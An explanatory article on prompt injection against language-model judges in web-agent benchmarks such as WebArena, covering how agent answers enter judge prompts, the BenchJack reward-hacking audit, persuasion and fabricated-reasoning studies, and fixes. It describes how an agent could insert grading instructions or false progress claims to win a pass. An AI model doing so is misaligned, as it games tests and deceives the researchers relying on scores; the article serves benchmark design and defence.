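# Prompt injection against LLM judges in web-agent evaluation

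## How web-agent answers are graded, and why a language model does some of it

A web agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating a web browser. At each step, it receives a description of the current page and chooses an action, such as clicking a link or typing into a search box, until it ends the task. Researchers compare web agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a procedure for deciding whether an agent succeeded at each one. In many benchmarks, a second language model, called the judge, makes part of that decision by reading what the agent wrote and returning a verdict. The judge receives the agent's answer and the grading instructions in the same prompt, so it can follow a sentence in the answer as if it were a grading instruction. This is prompt injection against a judge, and the damage it can do depends on grading details that a leaderboard doesn't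 show.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, give their agents a worked example in which a user wants to know the price of an HP inkjet fax machine. The agent sees a web shop's office-electronics page as a list of text elements, including a link with the product's name and a price of $279.49. It ends the task with the action `stop [$279.49]`. The text in the brackets is the final answer, which is whatever an agent submits when it ends a task. To grade it, someone must have recorded the right price beforehand, and that record is the reference answer. For WebArena's own questions, the authors and an outside annotator wrote the reference answers. Two people annotated each question, and a third settled any disagreement.

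Much later work builds on WebArena, which *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls the de facto standard for evaluating browsing agents. It has 812 tasks, made by filling in variables in 241 templates. The tasks run on self-hosted websites: an online shop, a discussion forum, a GitLab server for software projects and the management side of an online store, alongside a map and an offline copy of Wikipedia. The sites come as Docker images (packaged copies of a whole server), so anyone can restore them to their starting state, and the correct answers don't change over time. Some tasks ask for a piece of information. Others require the agent to reach a particular page or change something on a site, and these are graded differently.

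### Comparing text, inspecting the site, asking a judge

The check that takes the least computation uses ordinary code to compare the text of the final answer with the reference answer. WebArena has two versions of it. `exact_match` gives a score of one only if the two strings are identical, which suits questions like which customer has cancelled the most orders, where the answer is just a name. `must_include` gives a score of one if the reference answer appears anywhere in the final answer. WebArena uses it when certain key items have to appear but the wording around them doesn't matter. If a question asks for a customer's name and email address, the code checks for each separately.

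When the task is to change something, the final answer hardly matters, so the grading code inspects the website. One WebArena task is to post a forum question asking whether the user needs a car in New York. The code finds the most recent post, checks that its URL contains the name of the New York forum, and looks for the phrase "a car in NYC" in the body. Depending on the site, the code may get the content through a database query, a call to the site's programming interface, or a few lines of JavaScript that pick out one element of the page. For some navigation tasks, the code checks only the URL. If the user wants to see the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to them, the browser has to finish on exactly the right URL.

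The remaining check uses a language model to judge the final answer. WebArena's main function for this is `fuzzy_match`, which uses GPT-4 to decide whether the answer means the same as the reference answer. A verdict of "correct" scores one, and any other verdict, including "partially correct", scores zero.

In the evaluation protocol that Miyai and colleagues adopt from WebArena, these checks are called `string_match`, `url_match` and `program_html`. The name `string_match` is a little misleading because it covers `fuzzy_match`, which uses a language model to judge the answer, as well as `exact_match` and `must_include`, which match strings. Someone who reads that a benchmark grades by string matching could easily miss that a language model does some of the judging.

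*Surfer 2* (2025), which presents an agent for operating computers across platforms, still describes WebArena evaluation in terms of the same three checks: a URL match, a required element in the final page, and a model-based assessment, used alone or together. The model-based assessment had by then become a majority vote among five GPT-4.1 judges.

### Why free text calls for a judge

A correct answer can be phrased in many ways. If the reference answer is "2h58min", an agent that writes "2 hour 58 minutes" or "2:58" has also answered correctly, but `exact_match` marks both answers wrong. So does `must_include`, because neither contains the string "2h58min".

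Loosening the string comparison creates the opposite problem, because wrong answers can pass. The question behind that duration is how long it takes to walk and to drive between two places in Pittsburgh, and the right answer is 2 hours 58 minutes on foot and 21 minutes by car. An answer that swaps the two times is wrong even though it contains both correct numbers. The grader has to work out which time belongs to which mode of travel, however the agent phrases it, and a language model can do this more easily than a string search.

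Some tasks in WebArena have no solution. The user might ask for the shop's contact number when the site doesn't give one, and the agent should then report that the task can't be done. The reference answer is "N/A", but an agent may well explain the problem in a sentence of its own, so WebArena has a second judge function for such cases. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by ddkang, points out that the solution to an agent task may also be code, a series of API calls or a paragraph-long plan, none of which fits a fixed answer key.

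Benchmark designers can instead make the agent's output more uniform. Miyai and colleagues found WebArena vague about the form an answer should take, so for tasks they planned to grade by exact match, they told the agent to give only the answer. This helps with names and numbers, but they still used a judge for the rest.

Zhou and colleagues count 82 WebArena examples that require GPT-4 for grading, about a tenth of the benchmark. In 49 of them the answer is a date or a duration, so GPT-4 only has to match different formats, which a decent date parser could probably do as well. The other 33 are the main reason to use a language model as the judge.

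The authors checked 40 of their judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 39. They also generated dates and durations in different formats, 900 examples of each, with wrong answers drawn at random, and two versions of GPT-4 graded every one correctly. These results are good evidence that the judge tolerates harmless variation in format, but they don't show how it handles hostile text, because a randomly chosen wrong date contains nothing addressed to the judge. The judge also made a mistake on an ordinary answer, where ddkang reports that it failed to notice that 45 plus 8 is not 63.

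### Judges in later benchmarks

Later benchmarks kept the judge, and several gave it more to do.

- WebChoreArena has 532 longer chores on four of WebArena's sites. Its judge, GPT-4o, reads the agent's output and decides whether it means the same as the reference answer.
- Garg, Caples and colleagues, in *REAL*, set 112 tasks on replicas of 11 well-known websites. For information tasks the judge reads the agent's final text response against a rubric written for that task.
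- The VeriGUI Team (2025), in *VeriWeb*, poses 302 long research questions. The judge reads the question, the reference answer and the agent's prediction, which may include its reasoning, and gives a score from 0 to 10.
- *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before its construction. The judge reads the question, the reference answer and the agent's entire response, and must extract the final answer from that response before comparing it.

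Benchmarks vary a lot in how much of the grading they leave to the judge. In REAL, code grades the tasks that change something by comparing the data stored in the browser before and after the run. A task that combines a change with a question passes only if both the code and the judge approve. In VeriWeb and LiveBrowseComp, the judge grades every answer, because the agents search the open web and produce only text, so there is no website state to inspect. VeriWeb's judge is OpenAI's o3 according to the main text but GPT-4.1 according to an appendix, which makes it harder to find out how easily that judge can be misled.

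### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text supplied as data that a language model treats as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), a day after Riley Goodside had posted examples. Willison argued that the examples were a form of security exploit. Goodside had told GPT-3 to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained its own instruction, and GPT-3 followed that one instead of translating. Adding a warning that the text might contain such tricks didn't prevent this.

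Willison traced the problem to how programmers build software on these models. They append the user's text to a fixed set of instructions and send both to the model as a single string. Databases once had the same problem. If a program builds a database command by pasting in a username, a user can enter a "name" that contains a command, and the database will run it. This is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to send commands to databases. The standard protection is to send the command and the username separately, so that the database never treats the username as part of the command. Willison wanted the same separation between instructions and data for GPT-3, but was unsure whether anyone could build it. By April 2023 he had added a note calling such a separation "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the language model architecture of the time.

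The difficulty is that a language model takes in a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and continues it. Chat interfaces label parts of the sequence as coming from the developer or the user, but the labels are also tokens in that sequence. Training teaches a model to give some parts more weight than others, but this tendency is much weaker than the strict separation a database provides. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, draws the same contrast and says that current models "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". The agency blames developers who mix their own instructions with untrusted content and then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary separated the two.

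A judge fits that description closely. The developer's instructions are the grading rules, and the untrusted content is the agent's final answer. In a benchmark, the injection benefits the agent under test, or whoever wants that agent to score well, whereas in the translation example it benefits a user of somebody else's service.

Security engineers use the term "trust boundary" for the point where text controlled by the graded party enters a grading system. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor for agent benchmarks. One of its first steps is to map these boundaries by tracing where the agent's output flows into the evaluator. Their checklist has human reviewers ask "what if the agent controlled this?" about each input the scorer reads.

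In WebArena, the agent controls much of the text that the grader reads. It writes the final answer, and in the forum task it also writes the post that the grading code later fetches, so its text can also reach the grader through the website. If the fax-machine answer included an extra sentence telling the grader to accept it, `exact_match` would find that the strings differ and return zero. The code can have other defects, but it can't follow an instruction in the answer. If a language model judged the same answer, the extra sentence would appear a few lines from the real grading instructions, in the same language and the same stream of tokens.

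Benchmarks also differ in how much of the agent's text reaches the judge. REAL's judge receives the agent's final response. The judge in *LiveBrowseComp* receives everything the agent wrote in its response and has to find the answer in it, so it also receives any remarks the agent made along the way.

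## How the agent's answer becomes part of the judge's instructions

### The BenchJack audit

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues at UC Berkeley published results from BenchJack, their tool for auditing benchmarks. They wanted to see how far an agent could raise its score without doing the tasks (reward hacking). They started with cases others had already reported and sorted the design mistakes behind them into eight classes.

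| Flaw class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grading code share an environment, so the agent can interfere with the grading |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers while it works |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs text from the agent as program code |
| Judge prompt injection | The grader puts the agent's text into a judge prompt without protection |
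| Weak string matching | A loose text comparison accepts wrong answers |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring code skips a check or gives a pass by default |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have written itself |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access rights that the task doesn't require |

BenchJack takes a coding agent (Claude Code, in the published audit) through three stages. The coding agent first reads the benchmark's code to find where scoring happens and which inputs come from the agent under test. It then checks the code against the eight classes and records the location of each flaw. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it to see how high it scores. The exploit must use the benchmark's official entry point, must not change the benchmark's files before the run starts, and can rely only on information and actions that a model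 would have during a real evaluation. Ordinary code scanners help with some of this work, but Wang and colleagues warn that fixed scanning rules are less effective for logic flaws, in which they include judge injection.

An audit of ten benchmarks found 219 distinct flaws, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. Three of the ten, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and FrontierSWE, test software engineering. MLE-bench tests machine-learning engineering, and SkillsBench tests coding skills. Terminal-Bench covers command lines, OSWorld covers desktop computers, NetArena covers network management, and WebArena covers the web. AgentBench mixes several kinds of task.

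WebArena is the only one of the ten that the paper lists as using a language-model judge, and it provides the paper's worked example of judge injection. Two of WebArena's checks, `fuzzy_match` and `ua_match`, insert the agent's final answer into the judge prompt verbatim. The code doesn't add delimiters to mark where the answer begins and ends, or escape text that could imitate other parts of the prompt. No other structure separates the answer from the grading instructions.

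Readers can check this finding about WebArena's code against the published template, but it doesn't measure how often a real judge would follow an injected sentence. BenchJack's exploit passed all 812 WebArena tasks, mainly by opening files that contained the reference answers. On the tasks with a judge, the program standing in for the agent's model also answered the judge's calls, so the exploit never had to influence a real judge. Wang and colleagues also say they haven't shown frontier models using these exploits in normal evaluation runs.

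### What the two checks are for

`fuzzy_match` compares the meaning of an answer with that of the reference answer. `ua_match`, the judge function for tasks that have no solution, compares the agent's stated reason for giving up with the recorded reason the task is impossible. For example, if the user wants a shop's contact number and it is missing, an agent that reports this gives the correct reason. An agent that blames a broken login page is right that it can't finish the task but wrong about why.

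Comparing reasons is useful because agents often give up when they shouldn't. When Zhou and colleagues told their agents to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that had a solution. An agent that gives up this often will be right about many of the impossible tasks by luck, and its stated reason is some evidence of whether it understood the problem.

Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of their 82 GPT-4-graded tasks depend on each check, but their results allow a partial reconstruction. The success rates they report for agents on unachievable tasks, such as 77.78%, 58.33% and 8.33%, all fit a total of 36 tasks (28, 21 and 3 successes). The overall scores fit this total too. With 28 successes on those 36 tasks and 67 on the remaining 776, the GPT-4 agent would pass 95 of 812 tasks, which matches the reported 11.70%.

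If there are 36 unachievable tasks, the figure of 82 can't include all of them, because only 33 of the 82 have an answer that isn't a date or a duration. Perhaps the count excludes unachievable tasks because an answer of exactly "N/A" can be graded without a language model. If a judge grades the answer whenever an agent explains the problem in its own words, it can decide between 85 and 118 tasks, or about one in seven at the upper end.

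Later work has kept these checks. Miyai and colleagues use fuzzy matching for 24 of the 532 tasks in WebChoreArena. They reviewed the judge's verdicts on answers to those tasks from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and agreed with 70 of 72. In both disagreements, the reference answer used a product's official name and the model used a different one. The models were doing the tasks normally, so this is again evidence about honest answers.

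As recently as November, *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) used WebArena's original evaluators to test a web agent called Baya on tasks that WebArena had graded by `string_match`, the group that includes `fuzzy_match`. The paper took its task wording and corrected answers from WebArena-Verified, a revision of the benchmark, but kept the original evaluators for these tasks because Baya wasn't compatible with all of the new ones.

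### From the final answer to a score

For `fuzzy_match`, the path from the agent to the score has five steps.

1. The agent ends the task with the action `stop [answer]`. Its instructions tell it to put a text answer in the brackets, or "N/A" if it believes the task is impossible.
2. The grading code takes the question, the reference answer and the agent's final answer, and puts each of them into its slot in a fixed template. Programmers call this interpolation.
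3. The code sends the completed template to GPT-4 as the judge prompt.
4. GPT-4 replies with a judgement that should conclude with "correct", "incorrect" or "partially correct".
5. The code turns "correct" into a score of one and anything else into zero.

`ua_match` works in a similar way, except that the judge compares two reasons, and the reply that earns a pass is "same".

Interpolation is a normal way to build a prompt, and a judge has to see the answer somehow. But interpolation merges three separate pieces of text, each with a source the programmer could identify, into one. Only words and line breaks then mark the boundaries between the parts, and the agent can write those too. GPT-4 therefore has to infer from the wording which parts are instructions and which part is the answer.

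In the fifth step, the scoring code receives the judge's verdict but not its cause, so it can't recover the information lost in the second step. The score is one whether GPT-4 outputs "correct" because the answer matches the reference or because a sentence in the answer instructs it to, and the two results look identical on a leaderboard.

### An assembled judge prompt

Zhou and colleagues print the `fuzzy_match` template in an appendix. It begins with an instruction to "help a teacher to grade the answer of a student". The next lines say that the student may use different wording and that the goal is to decide whether the answer means the same as the reference answer. The three slots follow, with a line about the string "N/A" in the middle of them, and the request for a verdict comes last.

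Suppose a user asks how many of their orders are still pending. The reference answer is "3", but the agent submits "5" followed by a sentence addressed to the grader. This invented task keeps the prompt short, although `exact_match` would suit a bare number better. In the prompt below, square brackets stand for the template's longer instructions and the injected sentence.

```
[Instructions: help a teacher grade a student; accept different wording]
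question: How many of my orders are still pending?
reference answer: 3
[Instruction: how to read the string 'N/A']
student answer: 5 [sentence addressed to the grader]
[Instruction: conclude with a verdict]
```

WebArena's developers wrote the instructions about the teacher, the string "N/A" and the verdict. The question and the reference answer come from the benchmark's record of the task. The agent wrote everything after "student answer:" on the fifth line. The judge receives only the prompt, which doesn't identify who wrote each part.

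The label "student answer:" helps the judge a little by indicating what kind of text follows. But it marks only the start of the answer, not the end, and the template continues immediately with a genuine instruction. If the agent's answer contains a line break, the injected sentence can begin on its own line just above that instruction, with the same position and appearance as the developers' text.

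The line about "N/A" makes this worse because it's a real grading instruction that the developers put between the reference answer and the student's answer. A judge that ignored every instruction in the middle of the data would miss it. To grade properly, the judge has to follow this instruction but ignore one injected a line later, and it can tell them apart only by their content.

Wang and colleagues give the coding agent a short list of warning signs for this class of flaw: code that pastes agent output into judge prompts, missing delimiters or escaping, agent output placed before or beside the instructions, and judge replies with no enforced format. The WebArena template clearly has the first three. The fourth is less clear-cut, because the template includes a request for one of three verdicts, but only as an ordinary sentence, and the judge can write other text before the verdict.

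The paper's claim that the judge reads anything the agent writes "as instruction" is too strong, though. GPT-4's verdicts nearly always matched human judgement when Zhou and colleagues checked them, so it normally treats the agent's text as an answer to grade. In the example, it might well notice that 5 isn't 3 and reply "incorrect" despite the injected sentence. But the template leaves that decision to how the model reads the text, which the agent can try to influence through what it writes.

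### A field that accepts any text

A correct answer to the invented task is one character long, and many of WebArena's judge-graded tasks ask for dates and durations, which are also short. But the answer field accepts any text of any length, including sentences unrelated to the question. The instruction to put an answer in the brackets is only a request to the agent, and the `fuzzy_match` procedure that Zhou and colleagues describe doesn't check whether the text looks like a date or a number before passing it to the judge.

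The extra room is there because string comparisons reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. *AgentOccam* (2024), which presents a web agent and corrects some of WebArena's evaluators, gives another example, a grader that looked for "Dec 15th" and rejected "December 15th".

A judge that allows for different wording doesn't count additional words against the answer. `exact_match` would reject even the correct "3" if a sentence followed it. The `fuzzy_match` template includes an instruction to expect different phrasing, so a longer answer looks ordinary. An honest agent might explain where it found a figure or how it calculated it. The judge has to read those remarks too, at least enough to decide whether they change the answer.

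The field would be easy to narrow for a count or a date. A program could accept only digits for the pending-orders task, which would stop the injected sentence from reaching the judge. This is harder for `ua_match`, because a reason for failure is naturally a sentence. "The site doesn't list a phone number for the shop" and a sentence about how to grade the answer are both ordinary English prose, and a length limit wouldn't reliably allow the first and block the second. Even the repaired version of these functions that Wang and colleagues tested allows 2 KB of input, roughly 300 words of English.

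However, the agent can give its reason by choosing a code instead of writing free text. WebArena-Verified replaces the general "N/A" with named codes, such as one for information that doesn't exist and another for missing permission, as ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* explains. The same revision also replaced the judge with exact checks on structured output, according to ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*. So the benchmark didn't need the open answer field for at least some of these tasks.

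### One verdict decides the task

In WebArena, the judge's verdict often determines a task's entire score, so a mistake matters more than it would if the verdict were one of many small contributions. Zhou and colleagues let their agents take up to 30 steps on each task, but the score on a judge-graded question depends only on whether the judge's verdict is "correct". An agent that searched the right pages but miscounted gets zero, the same as one that never left the home page. If a sentence in the final answer changes the verdict, either agent gets the full point. Wang and colleagues make the same argument, saying that one successful injection has a large "blast radius".

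One task is worth about 0.12 percentage points of the WebArena score, usually too little to change a ranking. But an injected request to accept the answer doesn't have to mention the task, so the agent could attach the same sentence to every answer, whether the question is about orders, a walking time or a delivery date. If it worked on all 82 tasks that Zhou and colleagues count, and the agent had failed every one of them before, the score would rise by 10.1 percentage points. An increase of that size would have taken the best agent in their original experiments from 14.41% to about 24.5%.

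That is the maximum gain. The real gain would be smaller, because an agent would get some of those tasks right anyway and the judge would refuse some of the requests. The maximum depends on how much of a benchmark the judge grades. In WebChoreArena, the 24 fuzzy-matched tasks are worth 4.5 points. In VeriWeb and LiveBrowseComp, where a judge grades every answer, the same weakness would put the entire score at risk.

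For some WebArena tasks, the code calls the judge more than once. For the question about walking and driving times, it calls `fuzzy_match` once with the walking time as the reference answer and once with the driving time, and the answer should satisfy both. The second call would offer some protection if the two calls were independent. An injected sentence with a 60% chance of getting a wrong answer past one call would then get it past both 36% of the time.

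The calls aren't independent, though. Each one sends the agent's complete answer to the same model in the same template, and only the reference answer changes. A sentence that gets the judge to pass the answer in the first call is likely to work in the second, so the chance of passing both is probably closer to 60% than the simple calculation suggests. The second call was meant to check another part of the answer. It does that well when an honest agent has mixed up the two times, but it adds much less protection against an injected sentence.

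## What counts as injection, and what is only a false or persuasive answer

Injection is only one way to get a wrong answer past a judge. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer who uses a language model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses from a CV. The candidate can hide an instruction in the CV that steers the summary, but can also invent a degree or describe a dull job in glowing terms. Either of these might work as well as the hidden instruction, but neither is injection, because the model is still doing what the employer asked, only with bad information.

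A web agent's final answer is an injection when it changes the verdict because the judge treats part of it as instructions on how to grade rather than as evidence about the task. Evidence is anything that bears on whether the agent did what the user asked, including false claims. Instructions are any statements about what the judge should accept, overlook or reply.

Published definitions of injection come close but don't quite fit judges. *Attention Tracker* (2024) defines injection by its result, which is that text inserted into the data causes an application to carry out the injected task instead of the intended one. This works when a model asked to classify a sentence prints an unrelated word, because the switch is visible. A hijacked judge gives no such sign, because it still replies "correct" or "incorrect" as intended. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by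 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) defines injection by the model's mistake of treating data as instructions. This is closer to what a benchmark needs, but nobody can observe that mistake directly.

### Two comparisons

An answer counts as injection if some of its text changes the judge's verdict but would not have changed it had the judge read that text only as something the student wrote. If the judge fails the answer "5" with or without an added sentence, the sentence had no effect, however suspicious it looks.

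Anyone who can rerun the judge can make the first comparison by deleting the text. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, give a formal version for judges that rank two summaries. Let X be the texts under review, C a cue that has no bearing on their quality, and r the ranking. The judge is "cue-invariant" if

P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

so that adding the cue leaves the probability of each ranking unchanged. They kept the summaries fixed and varied the labels: none, correct ones, swapped ones, swapped ones that they later corrected, and a credible-looking badge that carried no information. The badge works as a placebo, because it shows whether any official-looking addition moves the judge. Using a dataset of 1,000 summaries, they found that judges often adjusted their explanations to fit the labels and badges.

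An injected sentence and flattery both violate cue invariance if they change the judge's verdict. A violation shows that something irrelevant affected the verdict, but not whether the judge followed the text as an instruction or accepted it as true.

The second comparison is harder, though an experimenter could approximate it by replacing the injected sentence with a neutral description of it. In the pending-orders example, the judge would grade "5" alone, "5" with the injected sentence, and "5" with a remark that the student also asked for a pass. The remark carries the same information without giving an order. If only the original sentence produces passes, the judge is probably obeying it, though the difference in wording could also explain the result. The experimenter would also need repeated runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran their GPT judges three times per item in *Can You Trick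 the Grader?* because those models vary a little even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

### Asking the judge, or looking inside it

A judge's stated reasons can omit something that changed its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judge models pairs of answers with irrelevant labels about the author or date, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer was labelled "2025" and the other "1950" than when the labels were swapped, but it never mentioned the date in its reasons. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on creative writing, also without any mention of it.

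Two open-weight models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, did mention the date in 46% and 57% of their factual verdicts, but still shifted by 37 and 32 points. So a judge's failure to mention a cue is poor evidence that the cue had no effect, and a judge that mentions a cue may still be swayed by it. Each condition had only 100 pairs and the models are old, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the gap between the judges' stated reasons and their behaviour is too wide for small samples to explain.

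Another option is to examine the model's internal state. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, point out that outputs alone can't show why a model disregards the boundary between roles. The model may have misidentified the source of the text, or identified it correctly and ignored the rule about which sources have authority. They trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations which role the model assigns to each token (system, user, tool output, the model's own reasoning or its reply). The training passages were identical except for their role tags, so the probes could only learn the effect of the tags. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

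This is the closest anyone has come to observing the second comparison directly, but it is hard to apply to benchmark judges. A probe needs the model's activations, which outsiders can't get for a closed model like GPT-4. The five roles also don't include "answer under review". In a template like `fuzzy_match`, the grading rules and the answer arrive in one string, so the tags don't distinguish them. Ye and colleagues write that a model should treat tool output as content to be "incorporated, but never obeyed", and a judge should treat an agent's answer the same way.

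### Applying the test to hard cases

Suppose an agent falsely reports that it has posted a forum question about needing a car in New York. WebArena's grading code would catch this because it looks for the post, but a judge that saw only the agent's report might well pass the run. Even if the report fooled every judge, it would be a false answer rather than an injection, because the judges would be using it as evidence, just as they should use a true report.

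Suppose the agent answers the pending-orders question with every number from 1 to 20. The list includes the correct number, so a substring check such as `must_include` would accept it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) confirms that WebArena's substring matching has this weakness. Injection isn't possible here because the grader is ordinary code. If a language model accepted the same list, it would be applying too loose a standard to the evidence. The paper's guidelines, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, have separate items for answers that list all the possibilities and for adversarial input to judges.

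Persuasive language is harder to classify. Hwang and colleagues had 14 judges score deliberately flawed maths solutions from 0 to 5, with and without a persuasive sentence. All 14 were susceptible to some degree, and telling the judge to guard against persuasion only partly helped. Across four judges and six benchmarks, a claim that an expert had checked the solution raised the average score in 18 of 24 combinations, with a mean rise of about 2.5% in those 18. By the test, that claim is false evidence. A plea to reward effort is closer to injection, since it is a request to credit something outside the grading rules.

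These effects are small next to the judges' ordinary leniency. Qwen 2.5 14B gave the flawed solutions from one benchmark an average of 3.57 out of 5 before any persuasion and 3.63 after the expert claim. Some of the 3.57 may be fair partial credit, but a score that high leaves little room for persuasion to raise it. Pleas of hardship even lowered the scores that Qwen 2.5 72B gave on all six benchmarks. Hwang and colleagues' example of such a plea includes an admission that the solution may have limitations, so the judge may have treated the admission as evidence against the solution.

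An official tone can persuade a judge by making a claim more credible. It can also lead the judge to treat the claim as part of the developers' instructions, which is injection even if the claim only states a policy and contains no command. Ye and colleagues found that models identify the source of a text more by how it sounds than by its tag, so this kind of injection is a real possibility. Whether a sentence counts as persuasion or injection could depend on the judge that reads it.

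A note to the grader isn't always suspicious. For example, one WebArena question has the reference answer "2h58min", and an agent might submit "178" with a note that the figure is in minutes. The note may well turn a fail into a pass, but it only explains what the answer means, and the developers instruct the judge to allow different wording. A note saying that anything within an hour is close enough would be suspicious, because it sets the standard for a correct answer.

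In an awkward case between these two, the note asks the grader to convert the figure to hours before comparing. If the judge passes the answer because it followed that request, the test strictly counts this as injection, even though the verdict is right. An answer can therefore contain an injection and still deserve to pass. Experiments avoid this problem by starting with wrong answers that the judge has failed and measuring the flip rate, the share that it passes once someone adds injected text.

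In the last case, a shopping task asks the agent to quote a customer review that contains a command to give a favourable verdict. An honest agent has to include the command, which is one way web text can reach the judge without anyone at the benchmark intending it. If the judge passes the answer because the quotation matches the reference answer, no injection has occurred, even though the command is in the prompt. Injection has occurred if the agent quotes the wrong review and the judge passes it by obeying a command in that review, even if the agent meant no harm. The test is how the judge used the text, not what the agent intended or whether the sentence is grammatically a command. A filter that deleted every command from agents' answers would damage the correct quotation.

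### False reasoning in *Gaming the Judge*

The most thorough study of a related problem is *Gaming the Judge*, published in January 2026 by researchers at the University of Michigan, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois. Its judges read the whole trajectory, the record of what the agent observed, thought and did, and decide whether the agent completed the task. Unlike `fuzzy_match`, they don't get a reference answer.

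The researchers took 800 trajectories from 659 web tasks, 300 of them from an existing collection that includes WebArena runs. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the agent's reasoning at each step and left the actions and screenshots unchanged. Nine vision-language models then judged the trajectories. Rewriting the reasoning can't turn a failed run into a successful one, so a robust judge should give the same verdict on the original and rewritten versions.

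Some rewrites changed only the style, making the reasoning sound more confident or more careful. Others added content: invented progress, invented website obstacles, or a more convenient reading of the task. Invented progress raised the false positive rate, the share of failed runs that the judge passes, the most on average. GPT-4o's rate rose by 27.3 percentage points, from about 29% to about 56%. The paper's headline figure of "up to 90%" is a relative increase of this kind, not the share of failures that judges passed. GPT-4o passed 41.8% of the failed runs that it had correctly failed before the rewrite. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini rose less, by about 7.5 points each, though o4-mini's still more than doubled from 6.4%. More confident wording alone typically added 5 to 10 points.

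In one example, the user wants a hotel package with check-in on 30 March, but the agent clicks 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash fails the run because of the wrong date. When the reasoning is rewritten to say that the agent selected the right date, Gemini passes the run, even though the list of actions still shows the wrong click. The rewritten reasoning contains a false claim about the task but no instructions to the judge on how to grade.

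Cases where the reasoning interprets the task in a way that suits the agent's result are harder to classify. In one example, an agent searches a site for cruises through the Suez Canal and finds none, and the rewritten reasoning presents the search as a thorough check that none exist. The judge counts this as a valid outcome. It may have accepted a claim about the website, or adopted a new standard of success from the text it was grading. Only the second would be injection, but the published verdict is consistent with both.

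The design isolates the effect of the reasoning well, but the labels are less reliable than they appear. GPT-5 decided which of the 500 newly collected trajectories had succeeded, and in a validation check it matched one person's verdicts on all 50 tasks. However, the precision and recall reported for two other models on the same check imply that only two or four of those tasks were successes, so the match is weak evidence that GPT-5 recognises success. If GPT-5 missed a success, a judge that correctly accepted it would be counted as giving a false positive. Such errors affect the baseline rates more than the increases, because each run keeps the same label before and after the rewrite.

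The remedies were only partly effective. A prompt warning the judge not to blindly trust the agent's thoughts reduced GPT-4o's increase from 27 points to 18, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 7.5 to 3. Removing the reasoning from the judge's input takes away the false claims, but it also made judges miss more real successes, evidently because honest reasoning helps them understand what the agent was doing. o4-mini's recall fell by about 13 points.

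### A wrong sum that nobody asked the judge to accept

Judges also make mistakes when no one is trying to influence them. Zhu and colleagues describe a WebArena task that asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Logan Airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. The agent reported 45 minutes for the walk and 8 minutes for the drive, but never stated the total, 53. The judge had to add the two figures to compare them with the reference, and it passed the answer.

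The agent gave a wrong answer in ordinary words, with no suspect sentence to delete, and the judge either added incorrectly or didn't add at all. Zhou and colleagues' hand check found an error rate of one verdict in 40. At that rate, a judge would get about two of WebArena's 82 GPT-4-graded tasks wrong without any injection. The sample is too small to take the rate literally, but it shows that a judge with a good agreement score can still make mistakes like this one.

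The checklist paper contradicts itself about whether WebArena validated its judge. The main text criticizes the benchmark for not doing so, but the item-by-item assessment correctly credits it with that validation. The assessment gives WebArena no credit for resisting adversarial input, which is a separate question.

An agent that does nothing is an even clearer case, because an empty reply can't persuade or instruct the judge. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's judge accepts an empty reply on tasks with the reference answer "N/A", so this agent passes 4.4% of the benchmark. (That is what 36 unachievable tasks out of 812 would give.)

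### Why the repair depends on the failure

| Failure | Example | A repair that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | A sentence in the answer sets the grading rule | Separate the answer from the instructions, or stop passing free text to the judge |
| False claim | The agent reports a forum post it never made | Inspect the website |
| Persuasion | The answer cites an expert's approval | Give the judge only the parts of the answer it needs |
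| Listing | The answer contains every number from 1 to 20 | Require a single value |
| Judge error | The judge accepts 45 and 8 as 63 | Do the sum in code |

Delimiters belong only in the first row. They may help a judge recognise that a sentence about grading came from the agent, but they don't protect against an ordinary false claim. "I have posted the question" is the kind of text that belongs between the markers, and a judge that ignores every instruction in an answer could still believe it. In the airport example, putting markers around the two durations would not have helped the judge add them correctly.

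Some repairs work against both false answers and injection. If code checks the forum for the post, it doesn't matter whether the agent lied about posting it or told the grader to accept the run. This is a reason to start with what causes a benchmark's false passes rather than with the most alarming label. Wang and colleagues place judge injection at the benign end of their severity scale, along with weak string matching, and rank running an agent's text as code as the most critical flaw.

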